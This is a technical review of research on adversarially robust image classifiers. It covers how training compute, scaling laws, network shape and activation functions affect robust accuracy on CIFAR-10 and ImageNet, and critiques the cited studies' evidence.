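When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on 20 million generated images for 2,400 epochs instead of 400, its robust accuracy rose from 63.69% to 67.31%, but the run took six times as much computation. Larger networks, more attack steps and longer schedules all require more computation. A gain from any of them may therefore reflect the extra computation, and using that computation another way might have improved robustness more.

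Other ingredients add little or no training compute, so extra compute can't explain their gains. These include early stopping, weight decay and label smoothing. Weight averaging needs only memory for a second copy of the weights. Once generated images exist, training on more of them also adds no compute if the number of training steps stays the same.

### Counting the operations

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, express the cost of training on one image in forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the network from image to prediction. Computing the gradient for the image alone costs about one more forward pass, and computing it for the weights costs about two. With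 K attack steps, TRADES then needs:

- one forward pass on the clean image, to give the attack a prediction to move away from
- two per attack step, or 2K in total
- two for the loss, one on the clean image and one on the attacked image
- four for the weight gradient, which runs back through both images.

The total is 2K + 7 forward passes, or 27 with the usual ten steps (K = 10), compared with three in ordinary training. By the same reasoning, PGD-AT takes 2K + 3, or 23.

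In a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a forward pass takes about 290 FLOPs per weight, because the network applies each weight at many positions in the image. With N weights and D training images, counting an image again each time the network sees it, the compute for TRADES with ten attack steps is

$$C\approx 27\times 290\times N\times D\approx 7822\,N D$$

Bartoldson and colleagues found this formula accurate to within 1% for all their runs. It excludes the compute used for validation, hyperparameter search and image generation. It also measures the amount of computation rather than the time taken, which depends on the hardware.

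Three of Wang and colleagues' networks show how compute can change a comparison. Each epoch has 50,000 images, so D is 20 million for 400 epochs. For the first network, C is 7,822 × 36 million × 20 million, or 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Training FLOPs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 0.6 × 10¹⁹ | 63.35% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 65.54% |
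| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 67.31% |

At equal training length, the WRN-70-16 is 2.2 points better than the WRN-28-10 but takes more than seven times as much compute. Training the WRN-28-10 for longer, with slightly less compute than the WRN-70-16 used, adds 4.0 points. The longer run also used more images and larger batches, but these account for only about 0.3 points of its gain. The WRN-70-16 was undertrained in this comparison. With five million images and 800 epochs, it reaches 67.92%, using about two and a half times the compute of the best WRN-28-10 in the table.

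### A grid of 320 networks

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out how much longer additional compute can keep raising robust accuracy. They varied six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Network | WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20, WRN-70-16 |
| Activation | ReLU, GELU |
| Loss | PGD-AT, TRADES |
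| Attack steps in training | 1, 2, 5, 7, 10 |
| Schedule | 100 epochs without weight averaging, 400 epochs with it |
| Data | CIFAR-10 alone, CIFAR-10 with 1 million generated images |

The options multiply to exactly 320, so the study seems to include every combination once. Such a grid could measure all the interactions that one-at-a-time ablations miss, but Debenedetti and colleagues instead fitted a model made of many small decision trees to 70% of the runs. It predicted the robust accuracy of the other 30% well. The model relied most on whether training used generated images, which loss it used and how many weights the network had.

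This ranking doesn't show how many points each ingredient adds, and it depends on which options the grid includes. It also can't separate the effect of weight averaging from that of longer training, because the networks with averaging trained four times as long.

The grid does show one interaction, between generated images and the other ingredients. Without generated images, robust accuracy varied widely with the loss and with averaging. Adding them made these choices matter less and network size matter more. This agrees with the finding that plentiful generated images make early stopping and CutMix largely unnecessary.

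To measure the return on compute, Debenedetti and colleagues sorted the runs into 19 bands by total FLOPs, took the most robust network in each band and fitted a power law:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\propto C^{\,0.01}$$

With this exponent, doubling the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 1.007, which would raise 60% to 60.4%. Ten times the compute would raise 60% to 61.4%. The paper gives the exponent to only one significant digit, so the gain from a tenfold increase could be from 0.7 to 2.1 points. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute.

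Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that extra compute helps adversarial training much less than it helps standard training. But they trained no networks in the standard way and give no exponent for comparison. CIFAR-10 would also be a poor dataset for the comparison, since ordinary networks already classify about 95% of its images correctly and have little room to improve.

The grid's limits also partly explain the low return on compute. No network trained on more than a million generated images or for more than 400 epochs, so much of the additional compute went into larger networks and more attack steps. In Wang and colleagues' runs with 20 million images, six times the compute added 3.6 points, about three times what an exponent of 0.01 predicts. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that additional compute helped more when training included generated images.

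### Results that were hard to reproduce

The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, well below the published records of the time. One of them, a WRN-70-16, was meant to reproduce a result from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, with TRADES, ten attack steps, a million generated images, 400 epochs and weight averaging. It reached 59.92%, compared with 63.58% in the paper.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their training code from scratch, following the papers, the released code and the advice in *adversarial robustness pytorch*. They rechecked the code and settings but did not find the cause of the 3.7-point shortfall. They suggest that the leading recipes are brittle, meaning small changes in the training set-up can remove much of the gain.

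Other groups have come much closer to the published results. Wang and colleagues worked from the existing reimplementation, and their baseline without generated images came within 0.1 points of DeepMind's. RobustBench also lists a WRN-70-16 from *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* at 63.35%, trained with a million generated images and a somewhat different loss. Debenedetti and colleagues' lower result is therefore more likely to come from an unidentified difference in their code than from a general failure of the recipe. If so, a detail missing from the written description can change the result by several points.

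The shortfall also affects the fitted power law. If the unknown difference harms large networks or long runs most, it flattens the curve, and the true exponent is higher than 0.01. Comparisons between laboratories also call for caution, because the 3.7-point shortfall is larger than the gain that Gowal and colleagues measured for TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU combined.

### A law for network size, images and image quality

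Bartoldson and colleagues avoided rewriting a training recipe by extending the code of Wang and colleagues, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, the official software release from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The two scaling studies are not fully independent, since Bhavya Kailkhura co-wrote both, but their designs differ a good deal.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used three generators with different numbers of sampling steps to produce seven levels of image quality, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They fixed the loss, attack, activation function, weight averaging, label smoothing and weight decay, but varied the learning rate and batch size with the amount of data, based on an earlier search. In the runs used for fitting, they used almost every image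 only once and included no original CIFAR-10 photographs.

The main fitted law predicts L, the TRADES loss on attacked test images. With the published coefficients, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to the limited number of images. The third remains however large N and D become, so the law also implies a ceiling on robust accuracy. Lower-quality images, which have a higher FID, shrink the second term but raise the third, and adding more images of the same quality can't remove that increase.

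Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted the law to the best images, then used three more sets to fit the effect of image quality. The law predicted the losses well on two held-out sets but fitted the very worst images poorly, so they also tried a more complex formula in which low quality limits the benefit of additional images sooner. A third method found the best network and number of images at each level of compute from the training curves, without using a formula for the loss.

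### Dividing a budget

With a fixed compute budget, the product of N and D is constant, so a larger network must train on fewer images. Making the network 1% larger reduces the first term of the law by 0.24%, and the matching cut in images raises the second term by 0.23%. The loss is therefore lowest when the two terms are almost equal.

Wang and colleagues' record network was far from this balance. It has 267 million weights and trained for 2,000 epochs, or 100 million images. For images with an FID of 1.65, the law gives a first term of 0.064 and a second of 0.109. Lack of data therefore hurt this network's performance more than lack of size, and a smaller network trained for longer should have done better with the same compute. All three of Bartoldson and colleagues' methods lead to this conclusion.

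The main law and the method based on training curves agree less closely on how to divide a larger budget. Under the main law, the best use of ten times the compute is a network about 3 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. Under the method based on training curves, these factors are 3.6 and 2.7 for images of good quality, and 5.4 and 1.9 for the worst images. The main law's factors don't depend on image quality because FID changes only the coefficients, not the exponents of N and D.

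Moderate departures from the optimal network size also add little training compute. According to the law, a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, by training on 2.2 times as many images. It then takes half as much compute to run, so a slightly undersized network is often the better choice.

### The compute-efficient networks

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained networks close to the recommended sizes, using one CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven generated images. The table compares two of them with the previous best Wide ResNet. The compute in the first and last rows is calculated from the formula. So is the number of images for the WRN-82-8, which was trained with the same amount of compute as the older network.

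| Network | Weights | Images processed | Training FLOPs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 79 million | about 340 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.71% |

The WRN-82-8 is 0.9 points more robust than the older network for the same training compute. It is also less than a third of the size, so it takes much less compute to run. Bartoldson and colleagues also report matching the old record with 20% less training compute. Another of their networks reached 71.7% after training only on generated images, so at this scale the original photographs are needed only to train the generators.

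The record rose by 3.0 points, and about 2.1 of them came with a roughly sevenfold increase in compute. RobustBench doesn't list training compute, so readers can't tell from its ranking how much of a gain came from using more compute.

Part of the 0.9-point gain at equal compute may come from something other than a better division of the budget. The WRN-82-8 is deeper and narrower than the WRN-70-16, and it trained on images from three generators instead of one, with a different share of original photographs. For the change in N and D alone, the law predicts a fall in loss of about 0.005, or roughly 0.4 points of accuracy by Bartoldson and colleagues' conversion. The same calculation gives about 2.5 points for the step to the WRN-94-16, so the predicted total is nearly right but is split differently between the two steps. These figures are rough because the coefficients are rounded. Bartoldson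 and colleagues also trained larger networks on the old budget with their own images, and robust accuracy fell as size increased, which supports the claim that the older network was too large.

### How much the law can attribute

The law is good evidence on the effects of network size, the number of images and image quality. It gives the effect of each at any level of the other two within the tested range, which an ablation around a single baseline can't do. But each variable also covers factors that its name doesn't suggest.

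The number of different images and the length of training were almost the same in the fitted runs, so D combines them and the law can't distinguish their effects. Wang and colleagues varied them separately and found that, beyond the first million images, longer training helped more than additional images did.

N does not capture the shape of the network. Gowal and colleagues had found differences of 0.7 to 1.0 points between a deep and a wide network of nearly equal size, about as much as the WRN-82-8 gained at equal compute. The study tested only Wide ResNets, so it does not show whether the exponents hold for other architectures.

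The WRN-82-8 also lies in a region that Bartoldson and colleagues excluded from the main fit. They dropped networks with fewer than 100 million weights that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks underfitted the large sets. This removed 12 of the 40 runs on the best images. Including them changes the coefficients only slightly, and the optimal size for the old budget stays near 90 million weights. The WRN-82-8's strong result is also somewhat reassuring, but the law's implication that smaller networks should be trained for longer rests on less data than the number of runs suggests.

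The coefficients include the effects of everything that stayed fixed, from TRADES to weight decay, so we can't use the law to determine how much these ingredients contribute or whether a different recipe would have the same exponents. Changing the recipe can still improve robustness. On RobustBench, a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images and a newer loss, the decoupled Kullback-Leibler divergence, scores 67.73%, compared with 67.31% for Wang and colleagues' network of the same design.

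### Related work since the two studies

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either fit on CIFAR-10 or disputed it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites Bartoldson and colleagues' results as background. Researchers have also studied the question in language models, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) is an example of how much a scaling result can depend on the training recipe. In its experiments on text classifiers, the compute needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78). When a weaker attack generated the training examples, no model of any size reached that target.

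In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. They studied a different family of networks, called 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. This makes it possible to prove a minimum level of robust accuracy. Their threat model was also different, because it limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of its largest single change.

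They also constructed a problem in which robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning. Each input has d − 1 large coordinates, each +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the large coordinates. An ordinary classifier can read the tiny coordinate and never make a mistake. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, however, and the classifier then has to know the label for each of the 2^(d−1) combinations of large coordinates. With n training examples it has seen at most n of them and can only guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy is at most

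$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{n}{2^{d}}$$

A perfectly robust classifier exists for this problem, but with d = 30, a million examples would raise the limit only to 50.1%. Photographs are much more regular, so the exponential requirement may not apply to them. Still, the construction shows that a lack of data alone can keep robust accuracy low, even when ordinary accuracy is perfect.

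## Network design under a fixed training recipe

The scaling law describes a network only by its number of weights. Networks with the same number can still differ greatly in shape, meaning how many layers they have, how wide each layer is and how the layers are connected. A fair comparison of shapes uses the same training recipe and networks of equal size. Size can be measured by the number of weights or the amount of computation, and in a Wide ResNet the result depends on which is held fixed.

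A Wide ResNet processes an image in three stages, each a chain of residual blocks. A block passes its input through two convolutional layers and adds the result to the input. From one stage to the next, the grid of image positions shrinks and the number of channels, or values per position, doubles. A layer with 3 × 3 filters and c channels has 9c² weights and uses each of them once per position. For a WRN-34-10, this gives:

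| Stage | Grid | Channels | Weights per layer | Multiplications per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 160 | 0.23 million | 236 million |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 320 | 0.92 million | 236 million |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 640 | 3.69 million | 236 million |

The three stages need equal computation, but the last one holds about three quarters of the weights. Moving weights from the last stage to the earlier ones therefore makes a network slower to train, even though the total number of weights stays the same.

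### A smaller last stage

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the number of blocks in each of the three stages of a WRN-34-10, using 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. They trained all 125 combinations with PGD-AT and tested them with PGD-20. Some networks with 20 million weights were more robust than others with over 80 million, and robust accuracy varied by about six points among networks with about 20 million. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half the weights of the standard network, which has five blocks per stage and ranked 45th.

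All the top five networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. If the depth of that stage made no difference, this would happen about 1% of the time. Narrowing the last stage instead, with width factors of 10, 10 and 4, cut the network from 46 million weights to 17 million and roughly matched the best depth setting. Removing the last stage lowered the result by two points.

Doubling all three widths then gave the WRN-34-R, with 68 million weights. Huang and colleagues (2021) compared it with a WRN-34-12, which has 66 million, under four training methods. They kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-20 accuracy.

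| Training method | WRN-34-12, AutoAttack | WRN-34-R, AutoAttack | Gain, AutoAttack | Gain, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 | 2.26 |
| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 500,000 web photographs | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The new shape helps with every training method. However, the search for it trained networks with PGD-AT and evaluated them with PGD-20, and PGD-AT is the only method for which PGD-20 greatly overstates the gain. The same rule raised the AutoAttack accuracy of two older designs, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121, by 0.81 and 0.20 points while removing some of their weights. For a third design, the paper gives the same figures as for DenseNet-121, to the second decimal, under two attacks, which is probably a copying error.

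The two networks in the table have nearly equal numbers of weights, but the WRN-34-R needs twice the computation. A separate group, Huang and colleagues (2023), later trained both with TRADES, along with a WRN-46-14, which needs about as much computation as the WRN-34-R but has almost twice as many weights. Averaged over three runs, robust accuracy was 51.97% for the WRN-34-12, 52.63% for the WRN-46-14 and 53.23% for the WRN-34-R. The new shape therefore gained 1.3 points over the network with a similar number of weights and 0.6 points over the one with similar computation. Even the smaller gain is well above seed noise.

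The finding that more parameters don't reliably improve robustness may depend on weight decay. The 2021 study used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ in all runs except those with photographs. At that value, Pang and colleagues also found a wider network less robust than a narrower one in one set-up, but at 5 × 10⁻⁴ the wider network was more robust. The large networks in the grid may therefore have needed stronger weight decay. The runs with photographs used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and showed the smallest gain from the new shape, but their data and training length also differed.

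Huang and colleagues (2021) explain their result with the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. A small constant limits what an attacker can achieve. For n fully connected layers, with h_j units in layer j and random weights of standard deviation σ_j, they derive an upper bound on its expected value:

$$L\le\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

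The bound grows with width if σ_j stays the same, but common ways of choosing the initial weights make σ_j proportional to 1/√h, which cancels that growth. The bound also doesn't explain the special role of the last stage, and neither do measurements of how strongly attacks changed a network's output. In those measurements, narrowing the first stage didn't make the whole network less sensitive. Narrowing the second stage did, but robust accuracy didn't improve, so reducing sensitivity doesn't always improve robustness.

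### Changing the blocks

Huang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 1,200 networks, varying the internal structure of each block and the proportions of the whole network. Their basic recipe was TRADES for 100 epochs with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and they repeated each experiment with different seeds.

The standard block has two 3 × 3 convolutions. A bottleneck block has one 3 × 3 convolution between two 1 × 1 convolutions, which mix the channels at a single position. The next change splits the bottleneck's 3 × 3 convolution into parallel groups of channels, and another splits it further into a chain in which each group also receives the previous group's output. The last change adds squeeze-and-excitation, which multiplies each channel by a factor computed from the average values of all channels.

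The table shows these steps on a network the size of a WRN-70-16. Each row keeps the changes above it. Accuracy is measured under a 40-step C&W attack because the paper gives no AutoAttack results for the individual steps.

| Block | Robust accuracy (C&W) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.52% | |
| Bottleneck | 55.07% | 0.55 |
| Parallel groups | 55.53% | 0.46 |
| Chained groups | 56.94% | 1.41 |
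| Modified squeeze-and-excitation | 57.78% | 0.84 |

This ablation isolates the effect of network design unusually well. All five networks have between 262 and 270 million weights and need nearly equal computation, and results differ by at most 0.27 points between seeds. The total gain of 3.3 points therefore comes from how the blocks are built.

Squeeze-and-excitation in its usual form lowered the bottleneck network's accuracy by 0.55 points, but adding the module's input back to its output turned this into a gain of 0.88 points. Parallel groups helped the bottleneck block but harmed the standard block, which did better than the plain bottleneck in small networks. Testing each idea only on a small standard network would therefore have led to rejecting some that help a large network.

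Larger filters did not generally help. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested all 64 combinations of filter sizes from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 across the three stages, and recommend 3 × 3.

### A rule for depth and width

They trained networks with 343 combinations of depth and 512 combinations of width across the three stages. They report no substantial correlation between depth or width and robustness, but their plot shows a rank correlation of 0.56 for depth and 0.22 for width. At those values, the deeper of two networks was more robust in roughly 78% of pairs, and the wider in about 61%.

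The best networks again had a small last stage. Averaging over them gave a ratio of 2 : 2 : 1 for the number of blocks in the three stages and 2 : 2.5 : 1 for the width factors. To balance depth against width, the researchers fixed the computation per image and varied the share

$$r=\frac{D}{D+W}$$

where D is the total number of blocks in the three stages and W is the sum of their width factors. Robust accuracy peaked near r = 0.7. A WRN-70-16 has r = 0.41, so by this rule it is too wide and too shallow. The WRN-82-8 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained has r = 0.62, so its shape may account for part of its lead over the WRN-70-16 at equal training compute.

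Combining the new block with the new proportions gives a family of networks called RobustResNets. The largest, A4, needs about as much computation as a WRN-70-16.

| | WRN-70-16 | RobustResNet-A4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks per stage | 11, 11, 11 | 27, 28, 13 |
| Width factors | 16, 16, 16 | 10, 14, 6 |
| Weights | 267 million | 147 million |
| Operations per image | 38.8 billion | 39.4 billion |
| Robust accuracy, basic recipe | 52.80% | 56.29% |

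With the same recipe and the same computation, A4 is 3.5 points more robust and has little more than half the weights.

Automated search has been less successful than these experiments. The same study trained three networks from earlier search methods, all needing about as much computation as a WRN-28-10. They reached 47.48%, 51.37% and 52.90%, compared with 51.66% for the WRN-28-10 and 54.42% for A1, the smallest RobustResNet.

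### Design gains under better recipes

The record of 61.10% without extra data came from training A4 with a stronger recipe that includes weight averaging, CutMix and 400 epochs. The earlier record, 60.07%, belonged to the WRN-70-16 of Rebuffi and colleagues. The advantage of the new design shrinks as the recipe improves:

| Recipe | WRN-28-10 | A1 | Gain | WRN-70-16 | A4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
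| Basic | 51.66% | 54.42% | 2.76 | 52.80% | 56.29% | 3.49 |
| Weight averaging and CutMix | 57.50% | 59.39% | 1.89 | 60.07% | 61.10% | 1.03 |
| 500,000 web photographs | 62.80% | 63.70% | 0.90 | – | – | – |

The better recipe adds 7.3 points to the WRN-70-16 and 4.8 to A4, a difference of 2.5 points. One likely reason is that standard networks gain less from added size under the basic recipe. Going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 adds 1.1 points under the basic recipe and 2.6 under the better one.

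Only the first row is a controlled comparison. In the other two rows, the Wide ResNet results come from DeepMind's papers, and Huang and colleagues (2023) describe no retraining of those networks. The lead of 1.03 points is about three times what seed noise would produce, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that differences between two laboratories' code can be larger than that, so the true effect of the design could be smaller or larger. The efficiency claim is less sensitive to such differences, because A2 reached 60.00%, nearly the same as the WRN-70-16, with 39 million weights and about a quarter of the computation.

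The opening figure of the paper plots the effects of block type, filter size, activation, depth and width next to the effect of the training method. From it, Huang and colleagues (2023) conclude that design can matter as much as the training method, or more. The figure doesn't compare like with like:

- The depth and width columns include networks of very different sizes, so they mix the effect of shape with that of size.
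- The caption doesn't name the training methods. If they are PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, the three used with the basic recipe, the column covers only the choice of loss.
- The accuracies are under PGD-20. For a WRN-28-10, those three losses differ by 5.3 points under PGD-20 and by 2.2 under the C&W attack.

It is fairer to compare network design with the whole training recipe. In the table, switching from the basic recipe to the one with averaging and CutMix adds 4.8 to 7.3 points, while changing the design adds 1.0 to 3.5. Design probably matters more than the choice between TRADES and MART, but less than the rest of the training recipe.

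### Design with plentiful generated images

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *RobArch* that studies of design often let network size vary, which makes it unclear where the robustness comes from. They compared components under fixed parameter budgets and drew up 18 guidelines. *Robust Principles* (2023), with the same first author, condenses the advice into three rules. The network should keep its ratio of width to depth within a set range, start with an ordinary convolution instead of cutting the image into patches, and use blocks with squeeze-and-excitation and a smooth activation function that has no learned parameters. The third rule conflicts with the 2023 results above, in which the usual form of squeeze-and-excitation reduced robustness.

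The paper reports gains in robust accuracy of 1 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, across several training methods and networks of 26 to 267 million weights. Its redesigned WRN-70-16 reaches 66.33%, compared with 65.02% for the standard version. Both figures are too high to have come from training on the original images alone, and the standard version's result is close to the 65.54% that Wang and colleagues reached with a million generated images.

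The gain is much smaller with Wang and colleagues' record-setting recipe, which uses 50 million generated images. RobustBench lists the redesigned network at 71.07% and the standard one at 70.69%, a difference of 0.38 points, or 38 test images. If large networks vary between seeds as little as Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 did, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.17 points. The gain would then be a little over two standard deviations, which is suggestive for a single pair of runs. The choice of test images adds uncertainty, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points if the two networks' results differ on 1,000 images.

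The fall from 1.31 to 0.38 points is only partly due to there being less room to improve, since the first gain removes 3.7% of the remaining errors and the second only 1.3%. A better explanation is that lack of data limited the record network more than lack of capacity did, as the scaling law indicates, so a design that makes better use of the weights has little to offer. By the same law, a network with 40% more weights would also gain roughly 0.38 points, so the new design may still be worthwhile. But the WRN-82-8 gained more, 0.9 points, at the same training compute.

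### The curvature of activation functions

Researchers have disagreed about whether smooth activation functions improve robustness, and the training recipe explains some of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues (2023) tuned weight decay separately for ReLU, SiLU, GELU and Softplus. The smooth functions mostly failed to beat ReLU with the basic recipe, but SiLU beat it when they added weight averaging and trained for longer. The smooth functions also worked well only when weight decay excluded the learned scale and shift of batch normalisation.

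Other work changes the shape of the activation function. A parameterised activation has one or more numbers in its formula that training can learn along with the weights. In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal found that such functions improve robustness, though Huang and colleagues (2023) point out that the paper didn't confirm this across network sizes and datasets.

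Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, propose that the important property of an activation function σ is its curvature, which they define as the largest absolute value of the second derivative σ″. The second derivative measures how quickly the function's slope changes. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so its curvature is infinite. SiLU's curvature is 0.5.

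To vary curvature, they used a family of functions with a sharpness parameter α:

$$\sigma_0(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big),\qquad \sigma_{k+1}(x)=x\,\sigma_k'(x)$$

The first function, σ₀, is Softplus and the second, σ₁, is SiLU, each with adjustable sharpness α. Each step from σ_k to σ_{k+1} doubles the second derivative at zero, which is α/4 for σ₀, α/2 for σ₁ and α for σ₂.

Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each of the three functions, using DAJAT, an adversarial training method that relies on augmentation, and raised α from 1 to 50. The functions gave quite different robust accuracy at the same α, but nearly the same at the same curvature, as long as the curvature was below 15. Robustness was highest at curvatures between 4 and 10. They found the same range with a WRN-28-10, with two other training methods and on CIFAR-100.

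| Activation | Curvature | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 51.69% |
| Mish | 0.36 | 48.75% |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.00 | 43.11% |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 54.57% |
| SiLU, α = 14 | 7 | 54.79% |
| σ₂, α = 7 | 7 | 54.49% |

Sharpening SiLU adds 6.7 points, far more than seed noise, though each figure comes from one run. Curvature can't be the whole explanation, because ELU has the highest curvature of the four standard smooth functions but the lowest robust accuracy. Ordinary SiLU scores 3.3 points below ReLU here, whereas Gowal and colleagues found it slightly better, so something in this recipe seems to put SiLU at a disadvantage.

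Yu and colleagues suggest that low curvature limits what the network can express, while high curvature makes the loss surface sharper. They show mathematically that σ″ contributes to the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. In their measurements, the overall size of these derivatives was smallest at curvatures between 4 and 10, but they trained the measured networks without attacks.

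The claim about expressiveness runs into a difficulty, because every function in the family is a rescaled copy of its own version at α = 1:

$$\sigma_{\alpha}(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\sigma_{1}(\alpha x)$$

Batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift before the activation. A network with α = 1 can therefore reproduce one with α = 14 by making those scales and shifts 14 times larger and multiplying by 1/14 in later layers. Changing α affects how training proceeds but not what the network can compute.

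Weight decay may be part of the reason. It shrinks the learned scales, which pushes the activation function's inputs towards zero, where a smooth function is almost a straight line. A larger α counteracts this. ReLU is unaffected, since rescaling its input only rescales its output. This would also explain why smooth functions did better in the 2023 study when the learned scales were exempt from weight decay. Repeating the sweep over α with the same exemption would show how much of the gain depends on curvature itself.

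## Whether the same ingredients matter on ImageNet

Almost all the ablations so far used CIFAR-10 or other sets of small images. ImageNet tests whether their findings hold for larger photographs. The standard version, ImageNet-1k, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Networks usually receive them at 224 × 224 pixels, which gives the attacker 150,528 colour values to change, compared with 3,072 in CIFAR-10. The usual limit on each change is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 value. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) calls this the most studied setting. RobustBench tests on 5,000 ImageNet images, so a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

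Full ablations are rarer on ImageNet because they take so much computation. A ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network with 29 million weights, needs slightly less computation per image than a WRN-28-10, but an ImageNet epoch has 24 times as many images as a CIFAR-10 epoch. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running their ablation on all of ImageNet would take 2,632 hours on a TPUv3 processor, which is about 110 days. The paper gives 179 days, so one of its two figures is wrong. Researchers save computation by training with one to three attack steps instead of ten, and by training only one network per recipe, so they can't measure how much results vary with the random seed.

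### Smooth activation functions

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that the jump in ReLU's slope at zero weakens adversarial training by making the gradients less useful for both building the attack and updating the weights.

To test this, they trained ResNet-50s that used ReLU to compute every output. In the gradient calculation, they replaced ReLU's slope with that of a smooth function, Softplus with a sharpness of 10, during the attack, the weight update, both or neither. They trained for 100 epochs with a single attack step and measured accuracy under PGD-200.

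| | ReLU's slope in the attack | Smooth slope in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU's slope in the weight update | 33.0% | 34.5% |
| Smooth slope in the weight update | 35.8% | 36.9% |

All four networks use ReLU at test time, so the 3.9-point gain must come from training rather than from a difference in what the networks can compute. The interaction between the two improvements is only −0.4 points, so their effects are almost independent.

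Replacing ReLU altogether helps more. The same Softplus reaches 38.7%. SiLU reaches 42.3%, which is 9.3 points higher than ReLU, with slightly higher clean accuracy and, according to Xie and colleagues, no additional computation. A smooth function that outputs zero for all negative inputs reaches 40.3%, so negative outputs don't explain the gain.

The experiment with ELU is the best evidence that the jump in slope at zero itself does harm. For negative inputs ELU gives α(eˣ − 1), so its slope is α just below zero and 1 above it. With α = 1 there is no jump, and robust accuracy is 41.1%. With α = 2 the jump is as large as ReLU's, and robust accuracy falls to 33.2%, about the same as ReLU's. A rescaled version that stays smooth for every α loses at most 0.5 points of robust accuracy over the same range.

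The size of the gain is less certain, because Xie and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on their ImageNet networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists accuracy under AutoAttack for two ResNet-50s from other laboratories, 33.18% for a standard one and 35.54% for one with GELU. The 2.4-point gap is not a controlled measurement, because the standard network was trained with three attack steps and the GELU network with one. Still, it is much smaller than the gain of at least 5.7 points from every smooth function in the 2020 study.

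The gain also shrinks as the network grows:

| Network | ReLU | SiLU | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 42.3% | 9.3 |
| Wider (ResNeXt-50-32x8d) | 36.7% | 45.1% | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50 with 380-pixel images | 36.9% | 44.1% | 7.2 |
| Deeper (ResNet-152) | 39.4% | 46.0% | 6.6 |
| Wider, deeper and with 380-pixel images | 46.3% | 51.2% | 4.9 |

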